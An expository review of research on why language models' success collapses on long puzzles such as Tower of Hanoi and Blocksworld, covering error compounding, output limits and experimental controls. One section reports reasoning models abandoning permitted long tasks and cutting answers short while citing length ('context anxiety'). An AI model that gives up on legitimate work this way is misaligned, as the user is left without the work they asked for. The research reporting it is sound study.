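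A heuristic that works in only some positions can produce exactly the same success curve as a constant chance of slipping on each move. Suppose a rule gives the right move everywhere except in certain traps, and each position has an independent chance p of being a trap. The system then completes n moves with probability (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a system that gets each move right with probability q = 1 − p. The curve is different if traps depend on the puzzle instead of occurring independently at each position. For example, if 30% of puzzles contain no trap however large they are, success levels off at 30%.

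Output limits are the simplest reason success can fall to zero without a failure of planning. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a model can write at most T tokens and each move takes t of them, it cannot write out a plan longer than T/t moves, so it fails any puzzle that needs more moves, however well it plans. In Tower of Hanoi, each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so doubling the limit makes room for only about one more disk. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made this objection to a widely publicized report that models' success collapses on harder puzzles, and argued for tests that separate output limits from reasoning.

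### What the shape still shows

A sharp drop in success is therefore, by itself, very little evidence about whether a system searches. But some features of a curve can rule out mechanisms, and the most useful check is to compare success rates before and after doubling the length of a plan. If every step has the same, independent chance of error, doubling the length squares the success rate. A larger drop means that something gets worse as plans lengthen. The error rate may be rising, or the system may have hit a limit on search, memory or output.

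If, for instance, the error rate rises in proportion to the number of steps taken, the logarithm of the success rate falls with n² instead of n, and the drop from 90% to 10% on Tower of Hanoi spans about 2.2 disks instead of 4.5. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a model like this for state tracking, in which the chance of an error at depth d is a base rate plus a term proportional to d, with an estimated slope of 0.001 per step. With a base rate of zero, success would be about 60% at 31 moves, 13% at 63 and practically zero at 127.

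If a success curve levels off above zero, either the cause of failure is absent from some puzzles or the system can recover from its mistakes.

Slow decline is harder to interpret, because mixing easy and hard puzzles is enough to produce it. Suppose half the puzzles in a test have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 10%. Overall success is 67% at 10 steps, 48% at 50 and 45% at 100. The error rate seems to fall from about 5% per step to 0.1% because the hard puzzles fail first, even though the rate stays constant within each puzzle.

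This problem has already caused a reversal in the study of AI agents. METR, a research organisation, plots agents' success against the time that people need for each task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted those curves about as well as METR's own formula. A constant rate predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible formula and found a declining rate for every model. But Ord had warned in 2025 that a mixture of tasks could make the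 rate appear to decline.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the warning applies generally. For a broad family of models in which some tasks are harder than others, the same success curve can come from error rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases. Running each task several times can, provided the runs are independent, because it shows how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. If the error rate within a task is constant, two attempts at length t are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at length 2t is to succeed. If the error rate rises, the two shorter attempts are more likely to both succeed than the longer one is to succeed.

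In one of Zhao's examples, three mechanisms produce the same success curve and differ fairly little in how often two runs both succeed. At the task length where a single run succeeds half the time, both runs succeed 33% of the time if the error rate falls, 36% if it is constant and 43% if it rises in proportion to time. Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data, containing tens of thousands of runs, and found no model whose error rate clearly fell. For five leading models, the results pointed to a rising rate in the older release, but in the newer one they depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising rate could mean that a model makes errors more often as a run goes on, or only that longer tasks are harder per minute. Telling these apart would require testing the same task at several lengths, which is much easier with puzzles than with software projects.

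### *Faith and Fate* and the case for pattern matching

The best-known argument that falling curves expose pattern matching comes from Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks: multiplication; Einstein's puzzle, in which clues determine who lives in which house with which pet; and picking numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two that are next to each other in the list. They represented each calculation as a graph of intermediate results and measured its depth by the longest path from the inputs. As the problems grew, accuracy fell from near-perfect to zero. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right.

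The researchers also base their case for pattern matching on tests of GPT-3, which they trained on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes in the training set but failed at larger ones, even when it was trained on written-out steps. The training data contained more of the partial calculations for problems it solved than for problems it got wrong. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the working, so those answers evidently did not depend on every step the model wrote down.

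Dziri and colleagues added a mathematical argument about compounding error. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, and let c be an upper limit on the chance of getting back to the right value after a mistake. Success after n steps, s(n), then satisfies

s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c) · s(n − 1) + c

This upper bound decays exponentially towards c / (c + ε). With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, it settles at 9%. When recovery is much rarer than error, it settles close to zero.

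The argument about compounding errors doesn't support the claim of pattern matching. The same inequality holds for a system that follows the correct algorithm with occasional slips, and Dziri and colleagues note that their results cover any accurate but imperfect method. The evidence for pattern matching is that the models failed at new problem sizes and gave correct answers with faulty working. That evidence is strong for the models they tested, but they all predate reasoning models.

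Errors may also compound more slowly than the inequality suggests. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only 5% to 10% of the tokens in a text depend on distant context, and that errors matter mainly at a few key decisions. If the number of these decisions grows more slowly than the text, the success rate falls more slowly than exponentially with the text's length. This seems plausible for an essay or a proof, where the wording can vary somewhat, but less so for Tower of Hanoi, where a single illegal move fails the whole solution.

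### Execution without planning

Sinha and colleagues tested how far success falls when there is nothing to plan. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words supplied the plan, so the task required only lookup, addition and state tracking.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, so the error rate was not constant. Long contexts may confuse models, or earlier mistakes may lead to new ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured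 accuracy at turn 100.

Both causes mattered. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a history with no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The first problem nearly disappeared in very large models, but the second, which the researchers call self-conditioning, did not. Qwen3's reasoning models showed no self-conditioning, and their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning never referred back to those answers, which may explain why. Deleting the history also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models.

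That protection probably doesn't extend to mistakes in material a model is asked to build on. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell by 10% to 20%, and the new answers repeated the structure of the old errors. This is a problem for written search, in which a model tries lines of play and leaves the failed ones in the text. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that in long answers, corrupting earlier statements harmed later ones more than correcting them helped.

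A task can produce a cliff even when its steps don't depend on each other. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked models to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, and also to add long numbers and multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They rejected the constant-error law on all 19 of their curves. Accuracy stayed high and then collapsed, at lengths from 7 to 344 depending on the model and task. Four formulas for a cliff fitted about equally well, so the curves do not reveal the cause. Because the fits treat the error rate as a function of total length, they also cannot show whether models go wrong late in a long string or do worse throughout it.

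Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reached the opposite conclusion about the shape, finding that the constant-error curve fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, so success rates can evidently fit that curve even while the error rate is rising. In one of the tasks, agents followed a hidden chain in which each link revealed only the next, so they could not plan ahead. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with four links, 87% with eight and 13% with sixteen. If the error rate were constant, doubling the chain's length would square the success rate, which predicts 76% with sixteen links. The success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs at each length, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

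An average across models can hide a model whose success rate falls more than a constant error rate would predict. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant error rate would predict 33.0%. The average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the 34% that the same calculation gives.

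An error rate can also appear to rise because the test gets harder. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row, writing a counter, adding two numbers and flagging any code it had seen before. The counter was right in all 8,000 steps. Errors in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. But the later steps included harder cases, because codes could reappear after 150 or 300 steps only late in the run. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the miss rate did not rise; the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It did wrongly flag more new codes as repeats, 1 of 3,860 in the first half and 39 of 3,740 in the second.

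Serval then added 10 to one of the model's own counter values. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct value, the model returned to the right count within two steps. A single error in state tracking could ruin a Hanoi solution in the same way, even if every later move were correct for the mistaken position.

Errors can also cluster on particular moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution method and asked for one move at a time, with no memory of earlier moves. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Different models struggled with different moves. Taking a majority vote among repeated answers works well for Tower of Hanoi, and *Solving a Million-Step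 LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used it to solve the puzzle with twenty disks, but on the hard Checkers Jumping moves the majority is wrong. A success curve for Checkers Jumping may therefore collapse at the first board size that contains a move the model consistently gets wrong.

### Controls that separate search from heuristics

Researchers can learn more by changing a puzzle in ways that should affect search and heuristics differently. The table gives the simplest predictions.

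| Control | Prediction for search | Prediction for heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Equal plan length, more legal moves | Reachable depth shrinks | Little change while the rule still fits |
| Obfuscation, which replaces meaningful names with arbitrary ones | No change | Success falls if the rule depends on the names |
| A small change that alters the best move | The choice changes with it | The old choice persists |
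| Positions where the greedy move loses | Success within the reachable depth | The greedy move |
| More thinking time | Slightly greater depth with each doubling | No gain |
| Supplying the algorithm | Success rises if the search budget was the limit | Success rises only if the system lacked the rule |

Increasing the branching factor, b, gives the most exact prediction. A search limited to 10,000 positions reaches eight moves ahead when b is 3 and five when b is 6. The effect disappears if a good heuristic immediately discards the added moves, so a success rate that stays flat as b rises doesn't rule out search. A decline doesn't prove search either, because, as *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) points out, a model that merely predicts the next move also has more wrong answers to choose from.

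Psychologists have used a related control for years. In *Differential Patterns of Planning Impairments in Parkinson's Disease*, Köstering, McKinlay and colleagues (2012) reanalysed Tower of London results from 60 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease. The puzzle has three coloured balls on three rods, and every problem took five moves. Some problems needed one preparatory move before any ball could go to its final place, and others needed two. A model with two groups of people fitted the data best. About 73% of participants kept 78% of their usual success rate on the deeper problems, and the other 27% solved almost none of them. The combined figure, 57%, describes neither group. Each person attempted only two problems of each type, so the estimates are rough, but averaging over language models, or over a model's easy and hard puzzles, could mislead in the same way.

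Obfuscation tests whether a system works from the rules or from familiar words. It can make a system that searches look worse than it is, because strange names are harder to keep track of and a model may misread the rules before it starts planning. It can also miss heuristics that depend on structure rather than names, such as Gupta and Nau's rule for Blocksworld, which moves a block as soon as it can go to its final position.

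A small change to a puzzle can alter the best move. In Sussman's anomaly, block C starts on A, the goal is A on B and B on C, and the right first move is C to the table. If the first goal condition is changed to "C on A", which already holds, the puzzle needs only one move, B onto C. A system that had memorized the original answer would still move C to the table. But the player that counts goal conditions would put B on C in both versions, so it would solve the altered one without looking ahead. The test therefore needs pairs in which a different shortcut fails on each version. A system that fails the altered version may also have overlooked the edit.

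The next control is a position where the greedy move loses, and the unaltered anomaly is an example. A move is greedy only under a particular way of scoring, so such a position rules out only players that score that way. A more sophisticated heuristic may solve it immediately, and a model trained on many chess puzzles may have learned that the surprising move is usually correct. Including ordinary positions, where the greedy move wins, exposes that habit. Greedy choices also affect later steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* found that step-by-step methods left the correct path early and rarely recovered, whereas explicit lookahead recovered from errors at every stage.

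Each doubling of thinking time lets a search look only log 2 / log b moves further ahead, where b is the number of options at each move, so a large gain in depth suggests that the model is using the time for something other than search. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, which needs no search, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four additions in a single turn without written reasoning, while the reasoning model R1 managed over 100. On the same task, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, at 80% accuracy or better. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones, which differ in training as well as thinking time. A cleaner comparison varies the time allowed to one model. Even then, a lack of improvement could mean that the model ignored the extra time or that it still had too little time to search the next level of the tree.

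Giving a system the algorithm is a better test of whether it struggles with planning or execution than of whether it relies on search or heuristics. If success rises, the system probably had trouble finding the plan, although a worked procedure can also help by showing the format of an answer. If success stays the same, the system may already have known the method, or it may be unable to carry out a long one. Scoring each move from a correct position helps distinguish these explanations.

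A system can also pass a well-designed control by learning a shortcut that works on the control itself. Neuroscientists found this problem in the two-step task, which they use to tell planning from habit. A subject chooses action A or B. A usually leads to state a and B to state b, but occasionally each action leads to the other state. Each state gives a reward with a probability that changes over time. If a subject chooses A, lands in state b through a rare swap, and gets a reward, a planner should switch to B, which usually leads to state b, while a habit learner should repeat A.

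In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated several kinds of learner on a simplified version of the two-step task. A flaw in the standard analysis made an ordinary habit learner look like a planner, but a known correction fixed the error. Another learner had picked up fixed rules, such as "after a reward in state b, choose B", and never considered where an action would lead. It looked like a planner even with the correction. The researchers thought such rules were most likely in animals with extensive practice at the task, and a model trained on thousands of puzzles of one design has had similar practice.

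## Tower of Hanoi and the dispute over sudden collapse

The best-known collapse in this field came in 2025, when researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that models solved small puzzles almost every time but failed every attempt at somewhat larger ones, and concludes that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said this supported his long-held view that neural networks break down on problems unlike those in their training data. Within days, critics objected that some of the solutions were too long to write out and that some of the puzzles had no solution.

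### The Apple experiment

The researchers used Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, Checkers Jumping and River Crossing. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents share a boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent, in the boat or on either bank, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people in puzzles with two or three actor-agent pairs, and three people in larger puzzles.

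To see what written reasoning adds, the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also ran o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's output. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator then replayed the moves. An attempt passed if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the goal state, even if it took more moves than necessary.

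On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones. The pattern held when the researchers gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks and almost never solved eight. R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of its attempts and never solved nine.

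As puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning before answering, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although most had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude. The researchers called it a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales. The drop isn't universal, since token use rises steadily in the corridor Sokoban levels described in a later section.

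They also extracted every complete solution that Claude proposed while thinking and ran it through the simulator. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then proposed wrong ones, which the researchers call overthinking. On medium puzzles, the correct solution tended to come late, and with eight or more disks, almost none of the Hanoi solutions were correct. In their printed example of overthinking, Claude solves a two-disk puzzle in three moves and then repeats the same answer six times. The prompt may be part of the cause, because Claude remarks that the goal seems to contain a typo and could be read as putting only one disk on the target peg.

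### Whether the models ran out of room

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, argued that the models were abbreviating long answers. In one replication, a model listed some moves and then wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader that checks only the list of moves would count this as a failure.

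Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so it is easy to check whether a full answer fits in 64,000 tokens. The table covers several ways of working.

| What the model writes | Tokens for 8 disks | Tokens for 10 disks | Tokens for 12 disks | Most disks within 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list of moves, once | 2,550 | 10,230 | 40,950 | 12 |
| The list once while thinking and again as the answer | 5,100 | 20,460 | 81,900 | 11 |
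| Each move and the new position while thinking (assumed to take 50 tokens), then the list | 15,300 | 61,380 | 245,700 | 10 |
| A short argument for each move (256 tokens) | 65,280 | 261,888 | 1,048,320 | 7 |
| The whole list so far, rewritten after every move | 326,400 | 5.2 million | 84 million | 6 |

Listing the moves once can't explain failures at eight disks, because the list takes up only 4% of the output limit. The objection about output length does hold above 12 disks, and the Apple researchers have since removed those sizes from their results. Lawsen also concedes that most models failed well before they reached the limit.

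The case is less clear if models also write out moves while thinking. Apple's prompt told them to include the "complete list of moves" whenever they explored a possible solution. In an early draft of the comment, Lawsen took this to mean rewriting the whole list at every step, as in the last row. That would have put the limit close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this; on large puzzles, they go straight to the final list. Lawsen moved the calculation to an appendix.

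The fourth row is more realistic. Its figure comes from the million-move experiment described below, where the shortest reply that worked out a single move took 256 tokens. Each reply had to include the positions of twenty disks, so eight disks would take somewhat fewer tokens. Still, a model that reasoned this carefully about every move would reach the token limit at about eight disks, so it has to reason more briefly on puzzles of that size or larger. That may cause mistakes even in attempts that end far below the limit.

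The Apple researchers reply that the models go wrong long before length becomes a problem. The first failed move typically comes around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. An answer cut short only for lack of space would be correct up to the point where it stops.

Those early failures in Tower of Hanoi are illegal moves, such as moving a disk that has another on top of it, because the simulator accepts every legal move. A player who merely couldn't see far enough ahead would make legal but unhelpful moves, since the smallest disk can always move. An illegal move suggests that the model has lost track of where the disks are or is continuing a memorized pattern after a slip, and neither is a failure of lookahead.

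Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length objection by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in instalments. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves, so no single answer was long. In ten attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is good evidence that a cap on output was not the only problem. Accumulated slips remain a possible cause, because the model still has to get all 255 moves right to solve the eight-disk puzzle.

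In a second version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. They did worse, struggling with four or more disks. In most attempts they made only legal moves but went back and forth indefinitely. This looks much more like a lack of planning, because the model tracked the position well enough to make legal moves but failed to pick out the ones that led towards the goal.

The Apple researchers also tested whether chance caused the collapse. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a long answer has many opportunities for a bad pick. When the researchers turned this randomness off for R1, it began failing at eight disks instead of nine. A collapse therefore does not require random picks, but a model that always picks its most likely token can still make mistakes. Without randomness, R1 also gives practically the same answer each time, and the puzzle has only one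 starting position per size, so the result at eight disks is roughly a single attempt.

### Models that stop trying

Lawsen suggested that models misjudge how much they can write. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six reasoning models with 270 Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks. A panel of language models read each piece of reasoning and judged whether the reasoning model had said the task was too long for it. The researchers could then separate failures in which the model gave up for that reason from those in which it tried and got the answer wrong.

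| Model | Failures in which it gave up, citing length | Failures in which it tried and was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The top two rows are the main reasoning models in Apple's study, and both refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles. This probably accounts for much of the fall in thinking tokens that the Apple researchers found puzzling, since a model writes less when it doesn't work through all 1,023 moves. But giving up explains only about a tenth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, and an even smaller share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

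The researchers call this behaviour "context anxiety". When they asked models afterwards how many tokens an answer had taken, the estimate was about 24% too high if the model had complained about length and 19% too low if it hadn't. Answers with such complaints were also less accurate, even after allowing for the model and the number of disks. A model may complain because it is already having difficulty with the puzzle, but a training experiment makes it more likely that the complaints contribute to the errors. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such complaints. The complaints fell by more than half, and accuracy improved more than it did after training on all correct solutions.

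Apple's figures also suggest that Claude worked differently as the puzzle grew. Marcus puts Claude's success rate with seven disks at under 80%. Even if it was close to 80%, a constant error rate per move would give about 64% with eight disks, but Claude solved almost none of the eight-disk puzzles.

The Apple researchers also found that Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. They regard this as a sign that the model applies its strategy inconsistently, and the mathematics of the puzzle supports them. The shortest solution for 12 disks starts by moving the top ten to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the solution for ten disks. If Claude was following the shortest solution, it failed with 12 disks on a move it had made correctly with ten. Chance may explain part of the difference, but Claude may also have decided to take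 less care because the answer looked too long to finish.

### Supplying the algorithm

When the Apple researchers put a solution method in the prompt, the models performed about the same and still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size. The researchers had expected an improvement, since following a method should be easier than finding one, and they considered this their most telling result. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, told Marcus that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent".

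One objection is that the models already knew the method. Many programming courses include solutions to Tower of Hanoi, and a model that can recite one gains nothing from reading it again. Lawsen tested this by asking models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens.

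The Apple researchers reply that they wanted to test reasoning, and that models have probably seen such programs in training. The programs do show that these models had a correct method available, so they probably didn't fail for lack of a plan. But recalling a famous program requires no lookahead, so Lawsen's test measures planning no better than Apple's.

To show that the result wasn't specific to Tower of Hanoi, the researchers repeated the test with Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no improvement. But the pseudocode they supplied for it tries each possible slide and jump in turn and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it still has to search. The Hanoi pseudocode does determine every move, but it is recursive, so the model has to keep track of which smaller transfer it is carrying out and which larger ones are still unfinished. The alternating rule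 is much easier to follow because it needs only the current position and the previous move.

When Pushkin and Abbé gave o4-mini the optimal strategy for Checkers Jumping, it still repeatedly got a few moves wrong, so better instructions don't remove every error. The Apple researchers were therefore right that models can fail to follow a method they have been given. These failures don't show that models can't plan, because following a method is a different skill.

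### River Crossing and the role of search

The Apple researchers were also surprised by how unevenly the models performed across puzzles. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing with three pairs, it went wrong by about the fourth move of an 11-move solution. They point out that this River Crossing puzzle has far fewer possibilities to search. Eight disks in Tower of Hanoi can be arranged in 6,561 ways, while six people and a boat have at most 128 arrangements, many of them forbidden.

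But the number of positions matters only to a player who searches, and Lawsen notes that a simple rule determines each move in Hanoi. River Crossing with three pairs has no rule as simple, and the right move often looks like a step backwards because people who have crossed must return. A system that knows the rule for Hanoi but has to search in River Crossing would show this contrast.

The researchers suggest instead that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing. This is doubtful, because books have printed the three-couple version for centuries, usually under the name "jealous husbands". Replacing the couples with actors and agents may still have made a memorized solution harder to recall, much as obfuscation does.

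In the printed reasoning, Claude misjudges which positions are allowed, a more basic problem that looking further ahead would not fix. On a puzzle with only two pairs, it rejects three legal crossings, saying they break a rule. It then accepts a crossing that leaves an actor with the wrong agent, and declares the puzzle solved.

Some of the larger River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because a three-person boat can carry at most five pairs across and Apple's original test included six or more. Lawsen objected that the models scored zero for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Apple left those sizes out of the latest version of the paper and replied that performance had mostly collapsed by three pairs anyway. The objection therefore invalidates the original results for six or more pairs, but not the failures on smaller puzzles.

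Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, or with a four-person boat even when there were 100 pairs and close to 200 crossings. It had the most trouble, and used the most tokens, with a three-person boat and four or five pairs.

The 100-pair result can be achieved without lookahead, because a boat for four permits a very simple routine. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over. No actor is ever separated from their own agent, so no crossing can break the rule. The routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. It is impossible with a boat for three, which can't hold two pairs. Such a boat can get at most five pairs across in total, and very few routes work for five. The model thus did best on the longest plans and worst on much shorter ones that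 probably require some search.

There is a similar question about what the Blocksworld test required. Lawsen quotes a prompt with the phrase "minimum sequence of moves", although the simulator accepted any valid plan. A model that followed this instruction would have attempted the much harder task of finding a shortest plan. The prompt in the latest version doesn't contain the word "minimum".

### A million moves without an error

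If execution errors cause the Hanoi collapse, preventing them should remove it without any improvement in planning. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports such an experiment by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Their system solved Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks using gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small, non-reasoning model.

The system called the model separately for each move. In each call, the model received the alternating rule, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. It never saw the rest of the solution, so its input stayed short. The researchers had found that the model's error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, which is very different from what happens when a model writes the whole solution in one go.

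Even one error in a thousand would be fatal over a million moves, so the system asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. Suppose that each reply is correct with probability p, that replies are independent, and that all the wrong ones agree with each other, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

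and the chance of solving a puzzle of s moves is this number raised to the power s. With p at 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of finishing the twenty-disk puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Even with p at 99%, a lead of four is enough for about 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need few extra votes.

Voting works well only because each call covers a single move. If each call produced hundreds of moves, few replies would be entirely correct, and the system would need a huge number of replies before enough agreed. The expected amount of computation rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

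The formula also assumes that errors are independent. To bring them closer to independence, the researchers discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens instead of trying to repair it. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long reply, the model misread the position early on and then repeated the same arguments until it ran out of tokens.

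The system required a lead of three votes for each move and made no errors, but one move needed 18 votes. In each of the wrong replies that the researchers print for that move, the model reads the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistakes disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk, and puts disk 13 on it. If most replies had made that mistake, voting would have selected the wrong move.

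The result makes it very hard to interpret the collapse at eight disks as a limit on how far ahead models can plan. The weaker model gpt-4.1-mini made over a million correct moves once it had a rule, an accurate record of the position and a way to catch errors. But it did no planning, because the rule determined every move. The researchers deliberately separated the ability to carry out a strategy from the "insight" needed to find one, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have found the rule by itself.

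It also helps explain why giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the puzzle in instalments didn't work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues adapted Apple's prompts, which give the rules but no method for solving the puzzle. Someone who takes over a Hanoi puzzle halfway through has to work out which stage of the solution it has reached. The Cognizant prompts avoided this problem by including the previous move, and voting removed most of the remaining errors.

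### Results published in 2026

Papers from 2026 still find collapses on these puzzles and disagree about what they mean. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) keeps the puzzle the same and varies the length of the answer by asking for only the first c moves of a ten-disk solution. The disks are numbered in a random order so that a model can't copy a familiar list of moves. Accuracy again collapses as c grows, and the curve fits a model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that reasoning hasn't failed. The fit is only moderate evidence for that, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve, but the design does rule out adding disks as the sole cause of the collapse.

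Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion closer to Apple's in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checkers Jumping. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped, often by more than 50%, above a certain size, which varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. They infer that the models depend on brittle heuristics.

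That inference fails for Tower of Hanoi because Utsho and colleagues assume that accuracy declines gradually in a system that really follows an algorithm and collapses in one that matches patterns. They note that, under their formula, a constant chance of error per move also produces a sharp collapse as disks are added. Their test would therefore class a system that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips as matching patterns. They define the point of collapse as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls most steeply, which doesn't distinguish a collapse from a gradual decline, since both have a steepest point.

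Their results do show that models Apple didn't test also collapsed. The newest models in these comparisons, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, are from 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

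## Blocksworld and planning-competition tasks

Blocksworld and the tasks of the International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs, offer much more variety than Tower of Hanoi. Each task has a formal description that a classical planner, a conventional program, can search for a plan, so planners and language models can attempt the same tasks. In 2023, GPT-4 failed most Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks. By 2026, the best model in one comparison solved slightly more competition tasks than the planners that had won the latest contest. It is less clear how much of that progress comes from better search.

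### PlanBench and the case that models only retrieve plans

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turns classical planning tasks into questions for language models. Its main set has 600 Blocksworld puzzles. The prompt allows four actions: picking up a block from the table, unstacking it from another block, putting it down on the table, and stacking it on another block. Moving a block therefore takes two actions, so the three moves that solve Sussman's anomaly count as six actions. The shortest plan for each puzzle has between 2 and 16 actions. A checking program replays each answer and accepts any plan that reaches the goal.

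The researchers later tested GPT-4, which solved 34.3% of these puzzles. It did not consistently do better on puzzles with shorter plans, as it should have if limited lookahead had been the problem. When given a list of legal actions and asked to describe the resulting position, a task that requires no planning, it was right only 31.8% of the time. This suggests that poor state tracking caused many of the failures. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) found a similar weakness in other models. On average, only the first 2.65 actions of a model's plan were legal, while a conventional planner's plans averaged 8.4 actions.

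Valmeekam and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose actions and relations had been renamed, which makes no difference to a classical planner. In "Mystery Blocksworld", picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking it becomes "feast", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of these puzzles, and 2% when the new names were random strings.

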